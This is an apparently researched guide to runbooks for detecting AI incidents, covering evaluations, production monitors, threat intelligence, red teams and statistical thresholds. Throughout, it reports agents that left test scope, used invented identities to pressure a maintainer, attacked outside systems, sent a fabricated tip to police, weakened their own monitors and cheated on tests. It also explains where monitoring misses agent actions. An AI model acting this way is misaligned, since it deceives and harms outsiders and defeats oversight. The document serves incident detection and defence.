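# Runbooks for Detecting AI Incidents: Evaluations, Production Monitors, Threat Intelligence and Red Teams

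## What is an AI incident, and what is a detection runbook for?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or compromise causes harm or breaches a limit set on it. Organisations that build or run AI systems learn of such events mainly from four sources. Evaluations are tests that measure how a model behaves. Production monitors are automated checks on a system in use. Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers and their techniques. Red teams are people or systems with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A detection runbook is a written procedure for what responders should check, decide and do when one of these sources produces a sign of a possible incident. The practice and much of its vocabulary come from computer security.

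A case from July 2026 shows why the four sources belong together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent offered harmful code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to push the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found 19 unauthorised real-world actions across 10 of 122 runs (8%), and found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards to see the most the models could do, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often ordinary products misbehave.

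Any of four people could have noticed this first. An evaluator reading the transcript of a failed run would see that the agent had left the exercise. An engineer might get an automatic alert at the first connection to the repository. The maintainer could write to AISI, or to the model's developer, about a strange contributor. A red-teamer testing the environment beforehand might have shown that an agent could reach live projects. Each would have different information. The maintainer knows that a pushy stranger offered bad code, but may have no idea that the stranger was a machine. The engineer can see that a connection was made but not why, and the red-teamer knows that a route exists but not whether any agent has used it.

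A signal is any observation that may indicate an incident. A signal that a monitor raises automatically is an alert, and one that comes from deliberate testing, such as an evaluation or a red-team exercise, is a finding. Triage means deciding whether a signal is real, how severe it is and who handles it. Some signals turn out to be near-misses, which are events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If a filter had blocked the agent's first connection to the repository, AISI would have had a near-miss. Instead, the agent breached a limit by reaching a real person outside the exercise, so the event is an incident even though nobody was harmed.

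### Three causes behind the same log entry

Suppose a company's AI assistant emails a customer file to an outside address. An attacker may have planted instructions in a web page that the assistant read. A user with a valid account may have asked for the file to steal it. Or the assistant may have sent it without being told to, as a shortcut in a legitimate task. The log entry for the email could look identical in all three cases, but the investigations would have little in common.

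After an attack, responders look for the planted text, the other sessions that read it and the systems it let the attacker reach. After misuse, they look into who holds the account, what else that person requested and which other accounts they run. If nobody instructed the behaviour, there is no intruder to remove and closing an account changes nothing, so responders have to read the agent's record of steps, look at how the task was worded and what the environment allowed, and check whether other copies of the same model have done the same thing.

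Official categories divide incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 May 2026, proposes two. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which someone jeopardises an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance by stealing the model, poisoning its training data or compromising a supplier. "Misuse or malfunction" covers incidents in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes harm. The examples of misuse include a state actor running offensive cyber operations through multiple accounts with one provider. The examples of malfunction include hallucinations, encouragement of a user's delusions, and reward hacking, where a model satisfies the letter of its objective in a way its designers did not want.

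Grouping misuse with malfunction makes sense for a standards body deciding which documents to write. It is less useful to a responder, because only misuse has a culprit. The working definition also requires harm, so the AISI episode would fall outside it.

The boundary between misuse and attack is also unstable. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for the same workshop, McGregor (2026) distinguishes accidents, security incidents and misuse, but notes that misuse becomes a security matter once guardrails exist. If a user gets a hosted model to serve a request it is not supposed to serve, that is a security incident, whereas the same request to a model with no such rule would only be misuse.

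### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for harmful behaviour that nobody requested.

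An executive order of 29 September 2026, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". For now, the new terms have the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so "SI" does not mean that a system outperforms people. The order also asks for a proposed new federal definition within 60 days, so the meaning may change. Agencies need not alter older documents, and NIST guidance from before the order still uses "AI".

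According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these safeguards, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

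Several words in the definition matter for detection:

- "Implicitly" brings in cases where no technical barrier fell. AISI had opened the internet to its agents, so reaching the repository took no break-out. What the agent breached was the scope of the exercise.
- "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. Actions caused by prompt injection (text planted in material that a model reads, in order to redirect it) therefore count as instructed. So do the actions of an intentionally backdoored model, one that somebody has altered to misbehave on a hidden cue.
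- "Significant" leaves room for judgement, and a runbook has to replace it with something that a tired engineer can apply at night.

A control incident originates from an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. The two overlap when an agent breaks into somebody else's systems, as happened to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agencies also give examples of control incidents that involve no hacking, such as unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outside parties and unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

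All of this is much less severe than what researchers call loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reserves that term for failures of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An agent placing one large order without permission could be a control incident, but it would not be a loss of control in this sense.

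TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls the rule on prompt injection a blind spot, because companies that deploy agents or are harmed by them will encounter injected behaviour too. The article is by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, who has an interest in a wide definition. The objection is weak for classification, because an agent that an outsider has hijacked already fits the older definition of a cybersecurity incident.

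His argument is stronger for detection. When an alert arrives, nobody yet knows whether planted text directed the agent, and finding out may take days. If the runbook applied only to confirmed uninstructed actions, responders would have to answer the hardest question before doing anything else. It is better to trigger the runbook on what the agent did and assign the cause later.

### What conventional incident response provides

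*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025; NIST SP 800-61r3) is the standard American reference. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident, in the statutory wording that NIST uses, is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law, security policies or acceptable-use rules. Triage determines whether an adverse event is an incident, which often takes further analysis.

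The publication replaced the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* of August 2012. In that guide, response was a circle: a separate team prepared, handled an incident, drew lessons from it and fed them into the next round of preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain that this suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and usually over within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. They therefore spread incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk:

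- Govern: set the strategy, expectations and policy for managing risk, and monitor them.
- Identify: understand the organisation's current risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks and compromises.
- Respond: act on a detected incident.
- Recover: restore the affected assets and operations.

Govern, Identify and Protect are broad, ongoing activities that support the response. Teams handle each incident under Detect, Respond and Recover, and feed lessons back into all six as soon as someone learns them.

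The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, still uses the older model. It builds on the *Incident Handling Guide* and has five sequential phases, from preparation to post-incident activity.

The 2025 revision no longer includes detailed steps for responding to incidents. It states that these details change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one static publication to keep up with them. It offers outcomes and recommendations instead, and leaves each organisation to write its own steps, which make up a runbook.

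The revision was not written with AI in mind, and the AI Safety Institute of Japan (Japan AISI) considers such frameworks inadequate for AI. It points to decisions whose reasons nobody can observe and to abnormal behaviour that operators cannot control. It also warns that responders who cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more of a system than they need to.

After the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, NIST set out a plan, without deadlines, to update SP 800-61. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B is less certain and has less existing practice to draw on, because security teams have long experience with intruders but very little with software that exceeds its instructions unprompted.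 Organisations that write runbooks now will have to develop their own guidance for the incidents Part B would cover.

### The parts of a runbook

People use "plan", "playbook" and "runbook" loosely, and some firms treat the last two as synonyms. The useful distinction is scope. A plan, like San José's, covers the whole organisation and names its phases and responsibilities. A playbook covers a class of incident, such as model theft, and deals with strategy: who takes part, whom to inform and what the options are. A runbook covers one kind of signal and gives steps that a person on duty can follow without calling a meeting. One playbook may draw on a dozen runbooks.

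A complete runbook has eight parts. The right-hand column gives an example of each part for one signal. The example and its time limits are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example: a test agent contacts an unapproved address |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which signal opens the runbook | The network log shows a connection attempt to an address outside the approved list |
| Checks | What to establish first | Did the connection succeed? Did the task call for it? Had the agent read any planted text? |
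| Decision rule | Which facts lead to which outcome | Succeeded and outside the task: incident. Blocked and outside the task: near-miss. Called for by the task: close, and correct the list |
| Owner | Who decides | The evaluation engineer on duty, with a named deputy |
| Time limit | How long the decision may take | 30 minutes, after which the owner treats the signal as an incident |
| Containment action | What limits harm before the cause is known | Stop the run, pause similar runs, revoke the credentials that the agent held |
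| Evidence to keep | What investigators will need | Network logs, the full transcript with tool calls, the model version, a copy of the environment |
| Closing condition | When the work is finished | Cause assigned, affected outsiders informed, and a replay of the run now blocked |

The decision rule is the hardest part to write, because it commits the organisation in advance. Without one, the person on duty has to decide what counts as "significant" on the spot, possibly close to a release date. The time limit also needs a default outcome, because if the run continues when nobody responds, an unanswered alert has the same effect as a dismissed one.

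Containment can also destroy evidence, because test environments are often disposable and shutting one down may erase the only full record of what the agent did. The runbook should therefore specify whether responders contain the agent or save the record first, and when the danger is great enough to stop the agent at once and accept the loss.

How strict a trigger can be depends on how well its detector performs. Three measures describe the detector's performance. Recall is the share of real incidents that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real.

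Take 10,010 agent sessions in a month, of which 10 contain a real incident and 10,000 are harmless. A monitor flags 8 of the 10 incidents, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 100 of the harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of 1%. Responders receive 108 alerts, and the precision is

8 / (8 + 100) ≈ 7.4%.

More than nine in ten alerts are false, even though only 1% of harmless sessions trigger one, because real incidents are so rare. About 10,000 harmless sessions produce about 100 false alerts, while the 10 real incidents produce only eight alerts. If every alert takes the full 30 minutes, the team spends 54 hours that month to find eight incidents.

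Precision is easier to track than recall because the team learns it by working through the monitor's alerts. Measuring recall also requires knowing about the two incidents the monitor missed, which produced no alerts. Someone has to find them another way, which is a practical reason to handle reports from outsiders and red teams in the same process as the monitor's alerts.

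## How do the signals of an AI incident differ from conventional security alerts?

A conventional security alert usually begins with a match against a list of things the security team knows to be malicious. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a consultancy's guide, gives the usual ones as file hashes, domains, internet addresses and processes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. When a laptop downloads a file whose hash matches known ransomware, the analyst who gets the alert already knows what the file does, which other machines to search for it, and that somebody almost certainly meant it to arrive.

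Other alerts come from standard rules that respond to volume, velocity or known attack patterns, such as a hundred failed logins in a minute, according to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*. The analyst learns less from these alerts but still assumes that something recognisable happened, that it would happen again under the same conditions, and that an intruder is probably behind it.

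### Bad files and intruders

The assistant that emails a customer file to an outside address uses its own valid credentials and the company's normal mail server, and the address may not be on any blocklist. If planted text caused the email, that text is ordinary prose. An attacker can reword it for every target, so a fingerprint of one version will not match the next. RockCyber points out that a prompt injection appears in the model's input and an unauthorised tool call appears in the agent's record of steps, and that a firewall log contains neither.

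Defenders also have less reference data to match signals of an AI incident against. Publicly known cybersecurity vulnerabilities have unique identifiers and standard vocabularies, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026). In March 2026 filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST for a similar database of AI vulnerabilities.

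Some AI incidents look like conventional security incidents to the outside parties involved. TechRadar lists the outside parties in agent incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. They include a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, the public library of Python software. Those 15 had a malicious file with a fingerprint that others could search for, whereas the agent's developer had a record of an agent doing something nobody had asked it to do.

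Of the assumptions behind conventional security alerts, the assumption of an intruder fits AI incidents least well. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents covered by the media between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. That figure is a poor guide to today's incidents, because it predates the spread of chatbots and agents and because companies have reasons to keep attacks out of the news. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes a forecast by Gartner analyst Craig Porter that internal policy violations, rather than malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. Those violations include employees sharing too much with a chatbot, so the forecast is weak evidence of how often models misbehave unprompted.

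According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definition of an incident does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The definition's phrase "without lawful authority" does not describe an agent that has permission to send email. Its clause on policy violations could cover emailing the file, but only if the company had a rule against doing so. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to give agents instructions that state the task's scope and restrictions. Responders can then also compare what the agent did with a written limit.

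### What a replay can show

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that AI outputs are probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce a harmful answer today and a harmless one tomorrow. Engineers therefore can't rely on the method they use for conventional software, which is to rerun the input to reproduce the failure, fix the code and run the input again to check the fix.

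Suppose a model reveals a customer's details in 5% of runs on a certain task. A customer complains, and an engineer reruns the task once and sees nothing wrong. A single replay misses a 5% failure 95% of the time, so the clean result is almost no evidence against the complaint. If the replays are independent and the failure rate is p, the chance that n replays all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the engineer needs that figure to fall to 5% or less:

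0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, it takes 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten replays would miss it 60% of the time. For the same chance of seeing a 1% failure, it takes 299 replays, and for a 0.1% failure, 2,995. Even a 0.1% failure would occur about a thousand times a day in a product that handles a million requests a day.

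Fifty-nine replays without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on this task is below 5%. The true rate could easily be 1%, so the clean replays do not show that the model is free of the fault. A replay that fails shows that the system can fail under the conditions of the replay, but one failure in one run is consistent with any rate from 5% to 100% at the same confidence. It may also have a different cause from the original failure.

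All of this assumes that the replay recreates the original conditions, but it often doesn't. The provider may have updated the model, or the web page with the planted text may have changed. In that case, even a thousand clean replays test a different system from the one that failed. Rerunning an agent that contacted outsiders may also lead it to contact them again, so the replay has to run in a sealed environment, which changes the conditions further.

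For these reasons, a failure to reproduce an AI incident is a bad reason for a runbook to close it. The original transcript shows that the event happened. Responders can replay it to estimate how often the event happens, which helps them judge severity and check a fix. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of repair because a single test pass cannot verify non-deterministic behaviour.

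### Microsoft's four difficulties

Microsoft names four properties of AI systems that make incidents harder to handle. It sells the monitoring products it recommends as part of the solution, but the difficulties it describes are easy to check against cases.

Some AI harms don't fit the categories security teams traditionally use, which are damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. When a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm, one of the malfunctions on NIST's workshop slides, no record has leaked, no data has changed and the service is running normally. An analyst with only those three categories will file the case under "other", and Microsoft warns that triage loses the signal there. The company suggests adding categories for content-safety violations, model manipulation, exposure of training data and misuse through natural language. It concedes that a longer list makes triage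 more complex and will leave staff more confused if they aren't trained to use it.

The severity of an AI incident depends on context. Microsoft contrasts a model that gives inaccurate medical information with one that gets trivia wrong. Context matters in conventional security too, since malware on a payroll server is worse than malware on a lobby display, but there an analyst can look up the machine in an inventory. A general-purpose assistant may answer a medical question and a trivia question on the same server within the same second, so a person or classifier has to read the conversation before assigning a severity to the alert. Microsoft would weigh who was affected, in what field and by what kind of content, as well as the number of records involved.

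An AI incident may not have a single cause. TechRadar reports Anthropic's explanation of incidents in which its models reached real organisations during tests. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the harness, the software that runs a model through a test. But the connection, the false information and the model's readiness to attack what it found all contributed, and correcting any one of them might have prevented the harm. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so calling this a configuration error would also understate the problem. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends that every system have a short-term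 containment plan before it goes into use.

The last difficulty is missing telemetry, meaning the records that systems automatically produce about their own activity. Conventional telemetry covers network traffic, logins, file changes and running processes. Microsoft lists different signs for AI incidents:

- unusual patterns in a model's outputs
- a spike in user reports
- a shift in the confidence scores of content classifiers
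- unexpected behaviour after an update

Many organisations do not record these signals, and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. The delay can be long. On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and TechRadar reports that it went undetected for 72 days, until late September. An outgoing message looks the same on a network monitor whether its contents are true or invented.

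Privacy rules can widen this gap. AI services often keep few logs, delete them early and anonymise what users type. These are good defaults for privacy, but they make it harder for an investigator to find out what a particular user saw. Microsoft advises organisations to resolve this conflict before an incident.

### What existing monitors miss

On 2 November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of the May workshop in Internal Report (IR) 8621. The report gathers practitioners' views, so it is better evidence of where the gaps are than of how large they are.

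Participants singled out three kinds of monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov. Network monitoring records which addresses machines contact, endpoint monitoring records the files and processes on each machine, and identity monitoring records who logs in and what their permissions allow. All three may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents.

When an assistant emails a customer file that the user only asked it to summarize, the network log records a connection to the company's own mail server. The endpoint log records the assistant's usual process, and the identity log records a valid account using a permission it holds. All of these entries are accurate, but none of them records what the user asked for.

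Changes in behaviour are even harder to detect, because there may be no single event to log. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), describes "silent drift" in a model's behaviour that may not trigger conventional alerts. A March 2026 NIST study, AI 800-4, found that operators struggle to detect gradual decline in deployed systems and that their logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*.

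IR 8621's technical priorities include "reasoning-layer telemetry", which would record activity inside the AI system that conventional tools do not capture. SC Media's guide says most organisations probably cannot collect all of it. Most production systems do not expose the model's internal reasoning, and where a platform offers a summary, nobody has verified that it matches the actual computation. The guide recommends instead recording a decision trace, which includes the information the agent had at each step, the action it chose and the result.

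A decision trace is enough to find planted text, because the text will be in the material the agent read. The trace is less useful when nobody instructed the behaviour, because it shows where the agent left its task but may not show why. A developer that runs its own model can often read the reasoning text as well, but a company that rents a model usually cannot.

The workshop's participants found AI incidents difficult to reproduce afterwards because a system can respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators need evidence captured beforehand. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told the workshop that forensics fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. RockCyber's guide lists what such a record would need: the prompt, the model version and its settings, the material it retrieved, its tool calls and the contents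 of its memory. The next request may overwrite several of these, and purging an agent's poisoned memory or shutting down a disposable test environment also destroys evidence.

Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may also each control part of the technical record, so workshop participants called for contracts with audit rights, incident notification and commitments to supply evidence. Keeping the records is also risky because prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information, a concern from the workshop that MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* also reports. NIST plans to examine how logging should change and may update SP 800-92, its guide to log management.

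### Why existing tools remain the base

These gaps do not justify a separate monitoring system for AI. SC Media's guide warns that a parallel system produces "a second console nobody watches", and Saul's abstract describes AI incident response as "not a new discipline". Agents' records are most useful in the tools security analysts already use, which collect and correlate logs (SIEM), monitor individual machines (EDR), manage accounts and permissions (IAM), and model each user's normal behavior (UEBA).

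In practice, the organisation sends each of an agent's tool calls to the SIEM as a structured event, with the agent's identity, its task and whoever delegated the task to it. A rule can then compare the agent's conduct with what it should be doing. SC Media's sample rule raises an alert if any of four things happens:

- The agent's credentials appear somewhere other than the environment where it runs.
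- The agent uses a tool that is not on the list for its task.
- The volume of its output exceeds the historical average by more than three standard deviations.
- It makes more calls to other systems than its delegated limit allows.

The rule needs no access to the model's reasoning, but it does need a written registry of each agent's tools and limits. According to the guide, most organisations don't have such a registry. It suggests starting with a manual list of the agents involved in high-consequence work.

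Another advantage of conventional logs is that the agent does not write them. A TechRadar article notes that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past, and advises checking an agent's report of what it did against the log of the system it acted on. The article criticises the three agencies for naming the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor while leaving out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The criticism is sound, especially for firms that rent agents, because the vendor holds the agent's record of steps and the firm may have only its own identity and cloud logs.

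Microsoft (2026) takes the same approach in its guidance for investigators, extending its existing methods to cover which agents are in use, what data they may access and whether they used that access as expected. One of its techniques, described by TechInformed, matches alerts that a model's response contained credentials with log entries showing that someone changed a deployment or listed access keys. Either record alone may be harmless, because the credential might be a dummy value from a test and administrators list keys as part of their job. Theft becomes a much more likely explanation when the two occur within an hour of each other.

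### The five kinds of signal compared

The table sets the conventional alert beside the four AI sources. The delays are rough orders of magnitude, and owners vary between organisations.

| | Conventional alert | Evaluation finding | Production-monitor alert | Threat-intelligence report | Red-team finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | A known bad item or an unusual pattern in network, machine or login records | A model's behaviour on fixed test tasks | Inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions in live use | Attackers' techniques, seen in the firm's own investigations or elsewhere | An authorised attack on the system |
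| Delay | Seconds to minutes after a match | Until the next test run: hours to weeks | Seconds to hours | Days to months after first use | Known at once to the team; days or weeks until the report |
| What a positive proves | The pattern occurred | The model can behave this way under test conditions | Something resembled what the monitor looks for | Someone used or demonstrated the technique somewhere | The technique works on this system as configured |
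| What silence proves | No match where sensors were running | The failure rate is below some bound on these tasks | Little, unless the team knows the monitor's recall | Almost nothing | This team found no way in during the time it had |
| Typical owner | Security operations centre | Evaluation or research team | Product safety or security team | Threat-intelligence analysts | Red-team lead |
| Usual error | Closing the alert because the account was valid | Rerunning once and closing | Treating the flag as a verdict, or ignoring it after many false alarms | Filing the report without a log search | Fixing the weakness without checking whether anyone had already used it |

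A positive from any of the five usually proves less than its label suggests. Microsoft's logs can mark a conversation as a detected jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards, but TechInformed reports that the company tells investigators to treat this mark as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 events an hour from one user in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, is also only a potential signal, because heavy use, an automated workflow or a test can produce that many. An evaluation finding can be an incident if the test agent got out of the test, but otherwise it shows only what the model is capable of.

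Threat intelligence is the source least tied to a firm's own systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuous information sharing, which serves collective learning, from incident reporting, which formally notifies an authority of a qualifying event. When a firm learns of a technique through information sharing, it must still search its own records for signs of that technique before it knows whether it has an incident.

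Conventional defenders can also mistake a lack of alerts for safety. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two exercises in which CISA's red team attacked organisations that had asked for a test. At the first, the team breached several workstations, raised its privileges across the domain and moved on to further systems, and the security operations centre flagged none of it. At the second, the centre caught and isolated the initial intrusion. Before the exercises, a lack of alerts could have meant safety at either organisation, and only the attacks showed which one had working monitors.

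## When does an evaluation result outside its tolerance become an incident?

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests that a team runs repeatedly on a model or system. For each measure in the suite, the team sets a tolerance, the range of results it will accept without investigating. A result outside that range is a finding, and whether it is also an incident depends mainly on who was using the system when the test ran.

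Suppose an evaluation finds that a customer-service model reveals personal data more often than its tolerance allows. If the model is only a candidate for release, no customer has used it, so the team has a release defect. It holds the version back and looks for the cause, but doesn't need to open an incident. It does need to open one if the same fault is already running somewhere. This may be the case if staff are using the candidate internally, or if it shares a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) with the version that customers use.

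If the suite is a scheduled check on a live system, the same result concerns people who are using the model now. The team should treat it as a signal of a possible incident and start timing its response under the runbook. The test shows only that the model can reveal data, but if the test prompts resemble what thousands of customers ask every day, the model has almost certainly revealed data to some of them already.

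A team may also run a test because somebody outside has complained. The event has probably already happened, and the test, like a replay, helps establish how often. A result inside the tolerance doesn't close the complaint, because the suite may not include the customer's situation. Complaints are important for detection. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

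The law mostly doesn't treat test findings as incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires harm that has occurred. California's SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. If a model deceived its developer's monitors during a test of hacking skill, the deception might still be reportable, because the test wasn't designed to elicit it. A runbook should therefore record what each test was designed to elicit.

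### Setting the tolerance

Suppose the old version of the model revealed personal data on 1.0% of test prompts and the new version does so on 1.8%. Chance alone will produce some difference between two runs, even if the versions are identical. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

SE = √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the average of the two rates (1.4%) and n is the number of prompts per version. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so the rise of 0.8 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Identical versions would differ by at least that much in about 13% of comparisons. With 5,000 prompts, the same rise is about 3.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

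The last column of the table gives the chance of catching a real rise from 1.0% to 1.8% if the team investigates every increase of more than two standard errors.

| Prompts per version | Standard error (percentage points) | Size of the rise in standard errors | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.2 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 3.4 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 4.8 | over 99% |

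A team with 1,000 prompts would miss this rise two-thirds of the time, so a difference of 1.5 standard errors would not show that nothing had changed.

These figures also assume that the prompts are independent. But 1,000 prompts may be 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and a model that fails one wording tends to fail the others. If the correlation within a scenario is 0.5, the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the rise is only 0.65 standard errors.

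A team can also gain precision by measuring the baseline more accurately, which takes less work than writing more prompts. If the team has run the old version often enough to know its 1.0% rate almost exactly, only the new run adds sampling error, and 1.8% on 1,000 prompts is 2.5 standard errors above the baseline. The baseline has to stay fixed, though. If every slightly worse version becomes the baseline for the next, the rate can rise from 1% to 3% without ever leaving its tolerance, so the team also needs an absolute ceiling.

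A team can also run the same prompts on both versions and compare the results prompt by prompt. Only prompts on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 18, including nine that both fail. The old version then fails one prompt that the new one passes, and the new version fails nine that the old one passes. The standard error of the difference is √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 prompts, so the difference of eight is 2.5 standard errors, compared with 1.5 when the team ignores the pairing. Pairing helps here because the versions fail many of the same prompts. If they had no failures in common, the standard error would be √28 ≈ 5.3 prompts and pairing would not help.

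How many standard errors the team should tolerate depends on the consequences of waiting. At a release gate, a larger test takes a day or two, but on a live system people are exposed in the meantime. Suppose customers send 100,000 requests a day that resemble the test prompts. A real rise of 0.8 points means 800 extra violations a day, or 5,600 by the next weekly run. If the company would put in an hour's work to prevent 100 violations, preventing those 5,600 is worth 56 hours. If an investigation takes eight hours, the company should investigate at once whenever the chance that the rise is real exceeds 8/56, or one in seven. If the violations are serious enough to justify an hour's work each, the threshold falls to one in 700.

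The tolerance for some behaviour should be zero. If a test agent contacts somebody outside the exercise, one occurrence is enough to declare an incident, and there is no reason to calculate a standard error first.

### Repeated looks and many metrics

With a 5% threshold, a stable measure will raise a false alarm in one run out of 20. A team that runs the check every day therefore has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks. Testing the accumulating results five times during a run, and stopping at the first breach, also raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14%.

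Large suites produce many more false alarms. With 200 stable metrics and a 5% threshold, the team should expect about ten in every run. After a few weeks, engineers will reasonably assume that any given breach is noise.

A team can reduce false alarms by keeping the 5% threshold and rerunning the flagged metrics on fresh prompts. On average, the rerun flags only 0.5 of the ten false alarms again, while a real rise of 3.4 standard errors has about an 85% chance of being flagged both times. This works better than the textbook remedy of dividing the threshold by the number of metrics. For 200 metrics, that would lower the threshold to 0.025%, or about 3.7 standard errors, and the rise from 1.0% to 1.8% would go unnoticed even with 5,000 prompts. Flagged results on a few severe-harm metrics should skip the rerun and go straight to an investigator.

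### The checks, in order

The order below starts with the checks that take the least effort, with two exceptions. If a test agent may have acted on real systems, responders should stop the run and save the logs before anything else, because a rerun could repeat the damage. If a live system may be causing severe harm, they should roll it back before doing the checks.

1. Rerun the test on fresh prompts, with the number of prompts fixed in advance. A team that keeps rerunning until it gets a pass will eventually get one. If a single run catches a real rise a third of the time, accepting a pass on the second attempt lets the rise through about nine times in ten.
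2. Inspect the grader, which is the program, model or person that marks the answers. A grader that starts to fail eight more harmless answers in every 1,000 produces exactly the rise from 1.0% to 1.8%. Somebody should mark a sample by hand without knowing which version wrote which answer. Surprisingly good results deserve the same check, since AISI has reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.
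3. Check the harness and the configuration: the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, tools and network access. Confirm too that the model can solve the task by permitted means, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for forbidden ones.
4. Read the transcripts, including a random sample of the passes. The score in a hacking exercise records whether the model found the hidden item, and only the transcript shows whose server it searched.
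5. Compare versions. Run the last good version in today's harness. If it now fails as well, the fault lies in the test or in something both versions share. If only the new version fails, undo its changes one at a time.
6. Estimate live exposure by multiplying the number of relevant requests, the share that reaches the faulty version and the failure rate. Then estimate how many people those requests came from.

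An owner who closes the finding as a test error should have to write down the evidence for doing so. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

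### What a clean suite misses

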